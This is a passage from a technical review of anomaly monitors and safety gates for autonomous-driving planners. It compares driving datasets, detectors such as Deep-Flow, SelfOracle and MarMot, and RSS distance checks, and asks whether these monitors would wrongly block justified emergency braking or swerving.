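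Jerk seems to have heavy tails too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Intermittent Control Properties of Car Following* (2016), a driving-simulator study, the distribution of jerk was more regular than that of acceleration and closer to a power law. Drivers may move the pedals differently in a simulator than on a road.

### Kinematic triggers and video reviewers

Naturalistic driving studies put recorders in volunteers' cars and search the data for crashes and near-crashes. The search usually starts with kinematic triggers, which are thresholds on quantities such as deceleration or yaw rate. Researchers take hard braking as a sign that the driver met a hazard, but a gate with a similar threshold would flag it as a sign of planner failure.

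The first large American study of this kind followed 100 cars around Washington, DC, for a year. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* reports that the study covered 2 million miles and 43,000 hours, and keeps 68 crash records and 760 near-crash records for analysis. That is about one near-crash every 57 hours. If each lasted three seconds, about one decision in 68,000 was made during a near-crash, which is close to the one in 100,000 assumed earlier for emergencies.

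The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) was much larger. According to the *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5.5 million trip files, and reviewers confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, about one event per 1,300 trips. If only one trip in 100 had set off a trigger, reviewers would have confirmed events in fewer than 8% of the triggered trips. The deceleration trigger had the highest share of real events, so hard braking is a better sign of danger than the other quantities tried.

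Steering triggers are noisier. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* describes a classifier that removes 42% of invalid yaw-rate triggers while keeping 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes. If there were 1,000 invalid triggers and 100 near-crashes, the classifier would leave 580 and 81, raising the share of real events only from 9% to 12%. A gate that used this classifier to let real evasive steering through would still block 19 of the 100 manoeuvres that avoided a crash.

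Counts of near-crashes also depend on how they are defined. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) counted only near-crashes that were the driver's fault and found between 73 and 185 per million miles, with higher rates for younger drivers. The 100-car total, which isn't restricted by fault, works out at 380 per million miles. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists one definition that needs only 1.5 m/s² of braking together with 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Many drivers reach both while slowing for a bend.

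Reviewing a sample of clips can give a trustworthy count without watching them all. UDRIVE's *Risk factors, crash causation* (2017), from a European driving study, describes searching for hard braking at a given time to collision, then having trained analysts review a stratified random sample of the results. The estimates account for each event's chance of selection. A developer could do the same with a gate that logs its flags without blocking manoeuvres, to estimate how many flags fall on correct ones.

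Reviewing a driving log cannot establish what would have happened if a gate had blocked the manoeuvre. *Crashing Left vs. Right* quotes the SHRP 2 definition of a near-crash as an event in which someone made a rapid, unplanned evasive manoeuvre and no crash followed. An event can meet this definition even if the manoeuvre was not what prevented the crash. Suppose a log records a driver stopping from 20 m/s for a pedestrian 28.6 m ahead. At constant speed, the car would have reached that point in 1.4 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, which may or may not be enough to clear the lane. The pedestrian might also have run or jumped back on seeing that the car was not slowing, but the log shows only what they did when it braked.

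*Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in the Criticality Metrics website's catalogue of danger measures, rates the measure's validity as high for analysis after the event, assuming that drivers react to critical situations. It rates validity at run time as low, because jerk makes danger measurable only once someone has reacted. A gate between the planner and the controls has the same problem, since the sudden movement it measures is the planner's reaction.

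The entry also rates lateral jerk as highly sensitive but not specific, because critical situations can occur without sideways acceleration. But missing such situations would normally count against sensitivity.

### Deep-Flow

More recent work replaces separate thresholds with a learned model of whole trajectories. Guillen-Perez (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, presents Deep-Flow, which estimates how likely a trajectory is in a given scene, and proposes using its score for "safety gates". Deep-Flow is therefore meant to detect trajectories that are rare for the scene, rather than rare overall.

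Guillen-Perez trained a trajectory model on 250,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each trajectory lasts 8 seconds, with ten positions a second, giving 160 coordinates. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation, reduces these to 12 numbers that retain over 99% of the variance. A neural network then learns a flow, a set of velocities that gradually moves random points from a normal distribution to where real trajectories lie. The velocities depend on the scene, including up to 32 nearby road users, the lanes and the traffic lights.

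To score a trajectory, the software runs the flow backwards from the trajectory to its starting point and keeps track of how much the flow stretches space on the way:

log p(z₁ | C) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂v/∂z) dt

Here z₁ is the trajectory written as 12 numbers, z₀ the starting point, p₀ the normal density, v the velocity and C the scene. Stretching spreads the probability more thinly, which lowers the score. A high score means a common trajectory. One evaluation takes 41 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.8 m.

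Training gives extra weight to winding paths and high jerk, without which the model failed to capture sharp braking. The weighting should make emergency manoeuvres look less unusual, which would help a gate avoid false alarms, but the score then no longer gives the probability of a manoeuvre in human driving. It is also uncertain whether the recorded driving is human. Guillen-Perez describes the data as expert human behaviour, while Chen and colleagues class Waymo's recordings as automated driving.

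#### The test set

Guillen-Perez tested Deep-Flow on 8,856 other scenarios, counting a scenario as critical if the car or another main road user braked harder than 5 m/s² or turned faster than 1.5 rad/s. Deep-Flow reached an AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.682 for a hard-braking rule. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random critical scenario as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

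The braking criterion counts every correct emergency stop as a critical event. It classes a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² for a pedestrian as a positive case, and one who holds speed and misses the pedestrian by centimetres as normal. A gate built to do well on this test would learn to block the emergency stop and allow the near miss.

No controlled swerve at speed can meet the turning criterion, a yaw rate of 1.5 rad/s. Sideways acceleration is speed times yaw rate, so turning that fast at 20 m/s would need 30 m/s², about three times what tyres can deliver. A vehicle can do it without skidding only below 6.5 m/s, on a circle of 4.4 m radius or less, which is about as tight as a small car can manage. The scenarios that meet the criterion are more likely to involve skids, cyclists, turning pedestrians or errors in the recorded heading.

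Deep-Flow's lead over the hard-braking rule is also not evidence that it detects danger better than simple rules do. If the rule used the same 5 m/s² limit as the definition of a critical scenario, it could never flag a normal one. Its AUC of 0.682 would then mean that it caught 36% of the critical scenarios and that the other 64% qualified only through their yaw rate. Adding the yaw-rate limit to the rule would give an AUC of 1, because the two limits together define a critical scenario.

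An AUC of 0.766 is also low for a gate. If the scores of critical and normal scenarios each followed a normal distribution with the same SD, a threshold that caught 90% of the critical scenarios would also flag about 60% of the normal ones. A threshold that flagged only 0.27% of the normal scenarios would catch about 4% of the critical ones.

#### The proposed cut-off

Guillen-Perez found that scores for normal driving form two groups, with simple driving at around 165 and complex urban driving at around 55. Critical events scored near 50, and none exceeded about 130. Guillen-Perez therefore proposes 130 as the threshold for a safety gate, and argues that critical events are "mathematically prevented" from scoring higher.

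A gate that accepted only scores above 130 would reject the whole group at 55, which is normal driving. It would also reject the normal scenario that Guillen-Perez uses to illustrate the method, which scores 90.1. In a test of numerical accuracy, the mean score was 55.4. If the scenarios in that test were typical, the group at 165 must be small and the gate would reject most driving. Lowering the threshold to 50 would let complex driving through, but also much of the critical group, because their peaks are only about 5 points apart.

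The gap above 130 is an observation, not a mathematical limit. If none of n critical events crosses a threshold, the true share that would cross it could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 events, but the paper does not give the number of critical events.

A gate on a live car would also have to compute the score differently. The scene description covers only the first 1.1 seconds of each recording, and Deep-Flow then scores the following 8 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out three seconds later, the model has no basis for predicting the stop. A live gate could update the scene in every cycle, which should help. The goal is harder to replace, because in the recordings the model is given the lane nearest to where the vehicle ended up, and a live gate can't know that in advance. If the gate took the goal from the planner's own trajectory, a plan that wrongly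 ended in the oncoming lane would be judged partly by whether it reached that lane.

Deep-Flow looks more useful for searching logs. The lowest-scoring scenarios included vehicles that crossed lane lines or cut corners at junctions without braking hard, which kinematic rules miss. Guillen-Perez suggests sending the most unusual 0.1% of logs to reviewers. A false alarm there wastes a little of a reviewer's time.

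### Anomaly scores, danger and false alarms

Other detectors allow a more direct comparison between unusualness and danger. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* scores five-second scenes from a Californian freeway by how badly a neural network predicts the vehicles' motion, then compares the scores with physical measures of risk. The strongest rank correlation was 0.31, with the measure of harsh closing between vehicles. The correlation with the shortest time to collision was −0.24, so more anomalous scenes tended, though only weakly, to have less time to spare.

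The anomaly detector flagged 2,832 scenes, and a rule that flags any time to collision below 1.5 seconds flagged 3,507. Of these, 1,932 scenes were on both lists. The detector missed 45% of the scenes below 1.5 seconds, and 32% of its flags fell on scenes the rule did not flag. Gates based on the two lists would produce very different results, though neither list is a record of real danger.

A limit on acceleration would not separate the two kinds of scene either. Peak acceleration averaged 4.85 m/s² (SD 3.82) in anomalous scenes and 2.93 m/s² (SD 2.33) in normal ones. One SD above the anomalous average is 8.7 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip, so vehicle tracking errors may explain part of the spread.

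TRAP, the detector in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns from simulated crashes, not from recorded traffic. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a driver's goals from their behaviour. TRAP uses this method to assign a reward to each moment of a drive, then trains a classifier on the crash labels described earlier. The developers cut off the ends of the training drives at random points so that the classifier would learn to recognise trouble early.

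The test used more than 14,000 simulated drives, labelled by fixed rules. One rule labels sudden braking as an anomaly, whatever the reason for it. Another labels sideways acceleration above 0.8 m/s², a level at which 20% of people in an earlier study reported discomfort. A car reaches 0.8 m/s² on a bend of 50 m radius at only 23 km/h, so this threshold would label ordinary corners as anomalies. However, the printed formula leaves out the time between frames. If frames are a tenth of a second apart, the rule would really apply above 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of grip, and would label hard evasive swerves instead.

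TRAP reached an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82.8%. It caught 90.2% of the labelled anomalies, and 75.4% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 44% of the test drives were labelled as anomalies and that TRAP flagged about 23% of the others. If one real drive in 1,000 contained an anomaly, about one in 250 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Guo and Su tested the two-threshold version of CUSUM described earlier, which they call Mode-Aware CUSUM, on recorded traffic from three public data sets. With one path-prediction model, it reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary CUSUM and 0.72 for a z-score detector. Its average precision, the share of alarms that are real averaged over all detection levels, was 0.111, compared with 0.053 for the ordinary CUSUM and 0.029 for the z-score detector, so even the best of the three raised mostly false alarms.

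The detectors had to find artificial changes, which Guo and Su made by slightly altering recorded paths, within what vehicles can physically do, to mislead the prediction models. This raised prediction errors on motorway data by 27% to 31%. Each alteration has an exact starting time, so detection delay can be measured, but a deliberately misleading path differs from a real emergency such as a pedestrian stepping out.

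The detector took an average of 8.2 steps to raise the alarm when Guo and Su gave it the exact distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when they did not. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 16 m in the first case and 25 m in the second, out of the 28.6 m to the pedestrian. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.035 per step, which by the paper's definition is one false alarm every 29 steps, or about every three seconds. In separate simulations with persistent error levels, the average time between false alarms was about 2,200 steps, or just under four minutes.

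The measure adds a further delay. The average error of a path forecast is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast period, so software cannot compute it in full until that period ends. With a three-second forecast, the car in the pedestrian example will already have stopped or hit the pedestrian by then.

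## Experiments with monitors that score unusualness

Recorded traffic contains few known faults, so researchers usually test how well monitors detect faults by creating them in a simulator or on a test track. These monitors run alongside a driving system and raise an alarm when its camera images, internal signals or outputs look unlike normal data. If the alarm were connected to a fallback, the monitor would work as a gate.

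The false-alarm rates depend on which cases the researchers treated as normal. These rates can measure the risk of blocking an emergency manoeuvre only if the normal cases include some in which the system correctly braked or swerved hard.

### Unfamiliar camera images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which scores how unusual the image from the car's front camera is. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained on the same images as the driving network. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Engineers can fit a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and set a threshold that a chosen share of those scores would exceed.

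SelfOracle still performed well when it had to raise the alarm about six seconds before the car misbehaved. The paper advises caution about this result because the anomalies on its test tracks were designed to grow steadily stronger. A monitor has time to react to slowly thickening fog, but it has only 1.4 seconds to react to the pedestrian in the running example.

Later studies use SelfOracle as a baseline. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses it alongside ThirdEye, which scores maps showing which parts of the image most influence the driving network.

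In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tested image monitors on a simulated emergency braking system. One network estimates the distance to a stationary car from the camera image, and a controller trained by trial and error sets the brakes. Each run starts at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m from the car, and the controller should stop the vehicle 1 to 3 m short of it.

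They built two kinds of monitor. One scores an image by how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs it. The other uses a network that maps normal images close to a central point, and the score is the image's distance from that point. Both convert the scores into conformal p-values, using 2,040 calibration images, and combine several p-values before raising an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos had warned in their 2020 paper that relying on a single p-value can produce so many false alarms that the system cannot operate. They also noted that a flagged image may be a rare one from the same distribution as the training data.

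The networks learned from images with rain of up to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything heavier as unfamiliar. The rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 m and the car hit the obstacle.

Of the 200 test runs, 108 stayed within the familiar range and 92 went beyond it. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 familiar runs and missed zero to two of the other 92. The average delay was 12 to 24 images, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 27 m/s covers 16 to 32 m. The counts are low partly because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same 200 runs.

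This experiment comes closest to testing justified braking, because the car should stop in every run. In the familiar run that the paper plots, the car stops from 27 m/s in 96 m, an average deceleration of 3.8 m/s². With the illustrative SD of 0.8 m/s², a z-score gate at 3 SD would flag that stop. The image monitors let nearly all such stops through because they do not score the braking and they learned from images from the same kind of run.

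However, 3.8 m/s² is below the 5 m/s² at which UN Regulation 157 treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre. Starting a run at 25 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle would require braking at 6.9 m/s². The monitors would probably accept that stop too, because they do not use the car's speed and their training images already show a car 45 m ahead. For the same reason, they would probably accept a controller that failed to brake, since the camera would deliver much the same images in faster succession.

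Harmless details can also raise the score. In one run under familiar conditions, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the score rose until the car had passed it. Cai and Koutsoukos reduced this effect by giving more weight to the parts of the image that most influence the distance estimate. The weighted versions took slightly longer to raise the alarm, partly because light rain above the limit of 20 barely affects the estimate.

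### Odd conditions that do no harm

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested whether monitors raise alarms in odd conditions that the driving system handles correctly. Its monitor, MarMot, changes the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, runs the driving network again and compares the two steering angles. Mirroring the image left to right should change the sign of the angle, so the score is |−s − m|, where s is the angle for the original image and m the angle for the mirrored one. The other four checks darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, which should leave the steering almost the same.

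Researchers tested MarMot on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape, and on recordings of a simulated car. On the robot, the threshold for each check was 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps. SelfOracle's method of fitting a distribution to the scores did not work for every monitor, because some sets of scores did not follow any known distribution. To avoid alarms from a single odd image, the software adds up the last ten scores, with more weight on recent ones.

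A lap in which the robot stayed on the track counted as a single false alarm if the monitor raised any alarms. Four of the five checks raised none in 65 normal laps, and the mirror check had a false-alarm rate of 10% on one of the two circuits. The 65 laps total only about 32 minutes of driving, so even a check with no false alarms in these tests could average one every 11 minutes.

False-alarm rates were much higher in odd but harmless conditions. Ayerdi and colleagues used mild image filters, physical disturbances such as a flashlight or an obstacle, and slightly faulty driving networks, all weak enough for the robot to complete its lap. With filtered images on the first circuit, the mirror check raised a false alarm on 50% of laps (13 of 26 recordings) and the darkening check on 23% (6 of 26). On the second circuit, the rates were 8% and 0%. With slightly faulty networks, the mirror check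 flagged 53% of laps on the first circuit.

The mirror check was also the best detector on the robot. It caught every run in which a badly faulty network drove the robot off the track, and 35% to 65% of the runs in which strong filters did. Three of the four versions of SelfOracle raised no false alarms in the harmless conditions, but they hardly ever raised an alarm at all, and caught at most 10% of the runs that left the track.

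SelfOracle did much better on the simulated car, where its best version caught all the failures caused by bad weather and 79% of those caused by faulty networks. It also raised false alarms on 17% of the normal stretches of road. Those stretches came from the recording that Ayerdi and colleagues used for training, so the false alarm rate on a new road would probably be higher.

One baseline's score is the standard deviation of the steering angles proposed by ten driving networks with different starting values. This measures how much the networks disagree, not how rare the steering is. The baseline flagged 3% to 7% of normal laps and up to 43% of laps with slightly faulty networks.

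Ayerdi and colleagues also calculated how well each monitor separated odd conditions that drove the robot off the track from those that did not. The mirror check had an AUC of 1.00 for faulty networks, but only 0.54 and 0.55 on the two circuits for physical disturbances, and 0.40 and 0.86 for image filters. The 0.40 means that harmless filters tended to score higher than harmful ones, which may be partly due to timing. When a filter drove the robot off the track, it usually did so within seconds, whereas harmless conditions lasted about a lap, so the score had more time to peak.

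### Rare scenes counted as unsafe

In other studies, an alarm in an unusual but harmless situation counts as a success. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their monitors on recordings from a Ford research car, using a network that estimates changes in the car's heading. Both the network and the monitors were trained on a drive in cloudy weather, mostly on a freeway. The test used 50 clips from that drive and 50 from sunny residential streets, and every alarm on a sunny street was counted as correct. The monitors raised no false alarms in the 50 familiar clips, but a gate that intervened whenever a car left a cloudy freeway for a sunny street would be useless.

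They also tested an end-to-end driver, a network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The researchers painted black lines on the road to mislead it as it turned a corner. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The alarms in the other 36 runs still counted as detections.

In *REDOUBT* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues score the planner's input and output separately. The input score estimates how common a scene is, using the planner's internal description of the scene and its confidence in its candidate trajectories. The output score uses a network that predicts whether the chosen trajectory will lead to an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area. They added both scores to four learned planners and tested them on scenes from Motional's benchmark.

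The "false positive rates" for the two scores measure different errors. For the input score, a false positive is a rare scene that the monitor accepts as familiar. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes, the monitor also accepted 50% to 67% of rare ones, depending on the planner and test mode. The threshold flags the other 5% of familiar scenes, which is the false-alarm rate in this report's sense. For the output score, a false positive is a drive without a violation that the monitor flags. With a threshold that catches 95% of violations, the monitor also flagged 49% to 71% of drives without one.

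Scenes counted as familiar if they belonged to the more common half of scene types, which made up 95% of the data. The planners learned only from these scenes. When Wang and colleagues combined the two scores, they classed a rare scene as potentially unsafe even if the planner drove through it without a violation. An alarm would therefore count as a success even if the planner had made a correct emergency stop in a rare scene. The combined monitor caught 90.5% of the cases labelled unsafe. Rare scenes without a violation contributed 10.7 percentage points of that total, and violations in familiar scenes contributed only 1.2.

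Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar data. The first lies outside the conditions for which engineers designed the car, such as a Chinese traffic sign encountered by a car built for Europe. The second lies within those conditions but is scarce in the training data, such as a rare European sign. A pedestrian stepping into the road is the second kind, since a car for city streets has to handle it. An alarm for unfamiliar data does not separate the two, although handing over control makes sense for the first and may be the wrong response to the second.

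Wang and colleagues recognise that their method could flag more situations than existing checks do. They suggest using it as extra information for the system's other decisions, such as asking a human to take over. Such a request would block a stop only if the car also discarded its plan while waiting for the driver.

### Drivers that learned in a simulator

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built a monitor that acts much like a gate on a small driving network. The network learned to drive on a simulated motorway by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. At each step it chooses to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The monitor compares the signals inside the network with those from 500 normal decisions. If they deviate too far, it replaces the network's decision with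 a fail-safe action.

The test used 1,000 normal decisions and 1,000 from each of three kinds of abnormal driving: constant braking, constant acceleration and repeated lane changes. Nine of the eleven outlier methods had an AUC of at least 0.99. The minimum covariance determinant, the robust method described earlier, had an AUC of 0.94.

For the crash test, Pintor and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of normal decisions, which at ten decisions a second would mean 3,600 false alarms an hour. A simulated drive lasts up to 40 decisions, so if the false alarms were independent, 98.5% of full-length normal drives would contain at least one. Successive decisions are correlated, so the real share would be lower, but probably still far too high for a car on the road.

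The monitor greatly reduced the crash rate in abnormal driving, but the test had no penalty for false alarms. Every alarm ended the drive, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first decision of every drive would have had a crash rate of zero.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested a newer monitor in the same simulator. A network forecasts the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half, and the score is the size of the gradient of the forecasting error. This indicates how strongly the network's internal signals would have to change to fit the path the vehicle took. On recorded traffic with new cities and weather, the score had an AUC of 0.71, while the forecasting error alone did no better than guessing.

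For the simulated driver, the forecasting network was trained on 10,000 drives without a collision. The test used 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision, and the score was taken one second before impact. The AUC was 0.999 for merging, 0.961 at an intersection and 0.958 at a roundabout. At the intersection, the AUC of the other methods was 0.64 to 0.68.

An AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. If the scores for safe drives and collisions at the intersection were normally distributed with the same SD, a threshold that caught 90% of collisions would flag about 11% of safe drives. A threshold that flagged only 0.27% of safe drives would catch about 39% of collisions. Collisions also made up half of the test but are far rarer on any road, so most alarms in service would be false.

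De Vita and colleagues found a more serious problem using recordings of city traffic. They removed one kind of driving from the training data, such as left turns or speeds above the median, and tested whether the monitor recognised it as unfamiliar. The monitor often gave the unfamiliar drives lower scores than the familiar ones, possibly because training had not worked properly on the reduced data. In those cases, a gate that rejected high scores would have rejected the familiar driving.

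### Doubt about the planner's output

Two papers from 2026 test monitors that focus on what the planner proposes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) has a monitor that measures a planner's uncertainty when choosing among its 32 best candidate trajectories. It combines the relative gap between the two highest scores with the entropy of the candidates' weights, which is 0 if one candidate has all the weight and 1 if all 32 have equal weight. The developers calibrated the threshold separately and tested the monitor on 160 other routes. They describe the combined score as a heuristic for detecting failures, not a calibrated probability of failure.

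Suppose a planner gives equal weight to braking for the pedestrian and swerving into an empty lane, and none to anything else. The gap between the best two options is zero, which indicates the greatest possible doubt, but the normalised entropy is only ln 2 / ln 32, or 0.2. Both options are safe, but whether the monitor flags the planner depends on how it combines the two measures. A planner that fails to detect the pedestrian might put nearly all its weight on holding speed, and both measures would then indicate confidence.

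*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Its monitors use a language model to judge whether the path is consistent with the reasoning, so they measure inconsistency rather than rarity. The test contained 9 unsafe cases and 91 safe ones. Monitors that judged the path relative to the car flagged 5 or 6 of the unsafe cases and 28 to 44 of the safe ones. Monitors that also accounted for the lanes flagged more of the unsafe cases and 18 to 38 of the safe ones.

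These false-alarm rates, between 20% and 48%, look poor beside the Vanderbilt results, but they are based on a stricter definition, which is the right one for a gate. Any alarm on a safe plan counted as false, however unusual the plan was.

### Emergency manoeuvres in the test sets

The table lists the cases in which an alarm would count as false, and whether they included justified emergency manoeuvres.

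| Monitor and driving system | Cases treated as normal | False-alarm rate | Justified emergency braking or swerving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, robot (Ayerdi and colleagues) | Laps on which the robot stayed on the track | 0–10% of normal laps, 0–53% of odd but harmless ones | No, the top speed was 0.4 m/s |
| SelfOracle's best version, simulated car (Ayerdi and colleagues) | Normal lane keeping | 17% | No |
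| Image monitors, braking system (Cai and Koutsoukos) | Stops in little or no rain | 0–2 of 108 runs | Justified stops in every run, but at roughly 3 to 4 m/s² |
| Image monitors, end-to-end driver (Cai and Koutsoukos) | Driving without painted lines | No alarm in the one run shown | None described |
| Image monitors, Ford recordings (Cai and Koutsoukos) | Clips from a cloudy, mostly freeway drive | 0 of 50 clips | None identified |
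| REDOUBT, input score (Wang and colleagues) | Common types of scene | 5%, set by the threshold | Possibly, but not counted separately |
| REDOUBT, output score (Wang and colleagues) | Drives without a violation | 49–71% | Possibly, but not counted separately |
| Gradient score, simulated driver (De Vita and colleagues) | Drives without a collision | No fixed threshold | Possibly, but not counted separately |
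| Discarded decisions, simulated driver (Pintor and colleagues) | Decisions in normal motorway driving | 10%, set by the threshold | Possibly, but not counted separately |

None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate for justified emergency manoeuvres, so their results do not measure how often a gate would block one. Some normal sets probably contain a few, but an overall false-alarm rate does not show how the monitor scored them, as explained earlier, and neither does an AUC. If 10 of the 1,000 safe drives in the test by De Vita and colleagues were safe only because the car braked hard, giving all 10 the highest scores would lower a monitor's AUC by at most 0.01.

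Researchers could measure the risk directly in the same simulators. In one set of runs, a pedestrian would step out and the planner would correctly brake at 7 m/s² or swerve. In a matching set, the planner would make the same manoeuvre for an object that does not exist. The false-alarm rate would be the share of runs with a real pedestrian that set off an alarm. By the 3/n limit described earlier, showing that this rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 justified manoeuvres without an alarm.

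## Experiments with checks that predict consequences

A gate can predict the consequences of a planned trajectory rather than measure how unusual it is. It compares the planned path with the positions and likely movements of other road users, and rejects the plan if it would lead to a collision or come too close to one. The checker in the doer/checker pattern usually works this way. Such a gate does not reject a plan merely because it involves hard braking, but it depends on an accurate picture of the scene and realistic physical limits.

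### A minimum safe distance

A safety envelope is the range of distances and speeds within which a car can still avoid a crash, provided that other road users keep to stated limits. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. When one vehicle follows another in a lane, RSS sets the minimum distance between them at

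d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or at zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the time the rear vehicle takes to respond. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front vehicle brakes at no more than b_max. The formula adds the distance the rear vehicle covers before responding to its stopping distance, then subtracts the front vehicle's stopping distance. Whenever the gap is shorter than d_min, the rear vehicle has to brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over.

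*AutoAgent0* tests RSS with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, these settings give a minimum safe distance of 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 m. The pedestrian in the running example is only 28.6 m ahead, so RSS requires braking. The table shows what three checks would do with four plans if the brakes act at once and the pedestrian stays in the lane.

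| Plan | Speed on reaching the pedestrian | z-score gate at 3 SD | RSS | Collision prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 m/s | 20 m/s | Pass (z = 0) | Reject | Reject |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 16.9 m/s | Pass (z = −2.5) | Reject | Reject |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 13.1 m/s | Reject (z = −5) | Pass | Reject |
| Brake at 7 m/s² | 0 | Reject (z = −8.75) | Pass | Pass |

The z-score gate sets an upper limit on braking, whereas RSS sets a lower limit when the gap is too short. RSS therefore accepts the emergency stop, but it also accepts a stop at 4 m/s² that hits the pedestrian at 47 km/h. RSS guarantees no collision only if the gap was safe to begin with, and this pedestrian stepped out well inside the safe distance. Directly predicting the collision solves this problem.

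RSS can also be too strict. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the same settings give a minimum gap of 56.5 m, or 2.8 seconds. A driver who keeps the usual two-second gap is 40 m behind, so a gate that enforced this minimum would brake in ordinary traffic.

In the simulations for *AutoAgent0*, adding RSS to a learned planner raised the average driving score on 160 routes from 66.7 to 69.5. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. However, the share of routes completed without a failure, such as a collision or running out of time, fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. When RSS was triggered, the software braked only if the braking plan scored higher than the planner's trajectory on a separate quality measure. In one run with animals crossing the road, RSS was triggered but the planner's trajectory scored higher, and the car hit the animals.

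### Errors that affect the outcome

Planners rely on forecasts of where other road users will go, and many forecast errors are harmless. If a car expected to go straight turns away from the planned path, the forecast was wrong but the danger has decreased.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that raises an alarm only when a forecast error makes the outcome worse for the car. A forecasting network generates M possible futures, and the planner calculates a cost for each, which rises as the car gets closer to other road users. The detector later calculates the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is at least as high as the (n + 1)th highest of the M forecast costs.

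Engineers can choose M and n without any driving data. If they define a failure as a real cost in the top 5% of the forecast distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most the probability that n or fewer of the M samples fall in that top 5%. With n = 0 this probability is 0.95^M, so 59 samples keep it below 5%. The limit on the missed-failure rate is then as high as 95%, because the two limits always add up to 100%.

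Farid and colleagues hand-labelled 2,568 forecasts from 260 city driving scenarios and found an error that mattered in 3.5% of them. At the best threshold, which they chose from the test results, the cost-based detector had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and missed 7.9% of the errors. A detector that scored how unlikely the other road users' movements were had a false-positive rate of 45.9% and missed 24.5% of the errors. At these rates, about 28% of the cost-based detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 6% of the other detector's.

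They also tested the detectors on 3,890 forecasts from human driving without collisions. The unlikelihood score raised an alarm on 58.5% of them and the cost-based detector on 5.4% to 6.4%, depending on its settings. Some of these alarms were useful, such as one raised when a pedestrian whom the network expected to stand still moved quickly towards the car at a crossing.

An alarm from this detector means the old forecast has failed. In the pedestrian example, the alarm would come as the pedestrian steps out, and the right response would be to discard the plan made before then. A gate that used the alarm to reject the new plan would block the emergency stop. The braking itself should not trigger an alarm, because discomfort adds the same amount to the forecast and real costs as long as the car follows its plan. The experiment did not test this, because the planner could not brake harder than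 2 m/s².

Perception can also miss a road user. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called SPARQ to rate plans as safe, risky or critical. Its inputs include the plan, the scene as the planner perceives it, and a separate perception monitor's estimate of the position and speed of a missed road user.

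To make the training data, the researchers removed vehicles from recorded scenes, had a rule-based planner plan without them, and scored the plans with the vehicles put back. In scenes with no vehicle near the chosen spot, they added one. The scoring rules put avoiding collisions first, then staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. SPARQ learned to predict the scores, and its predictions are quick enough for use in a moving car.

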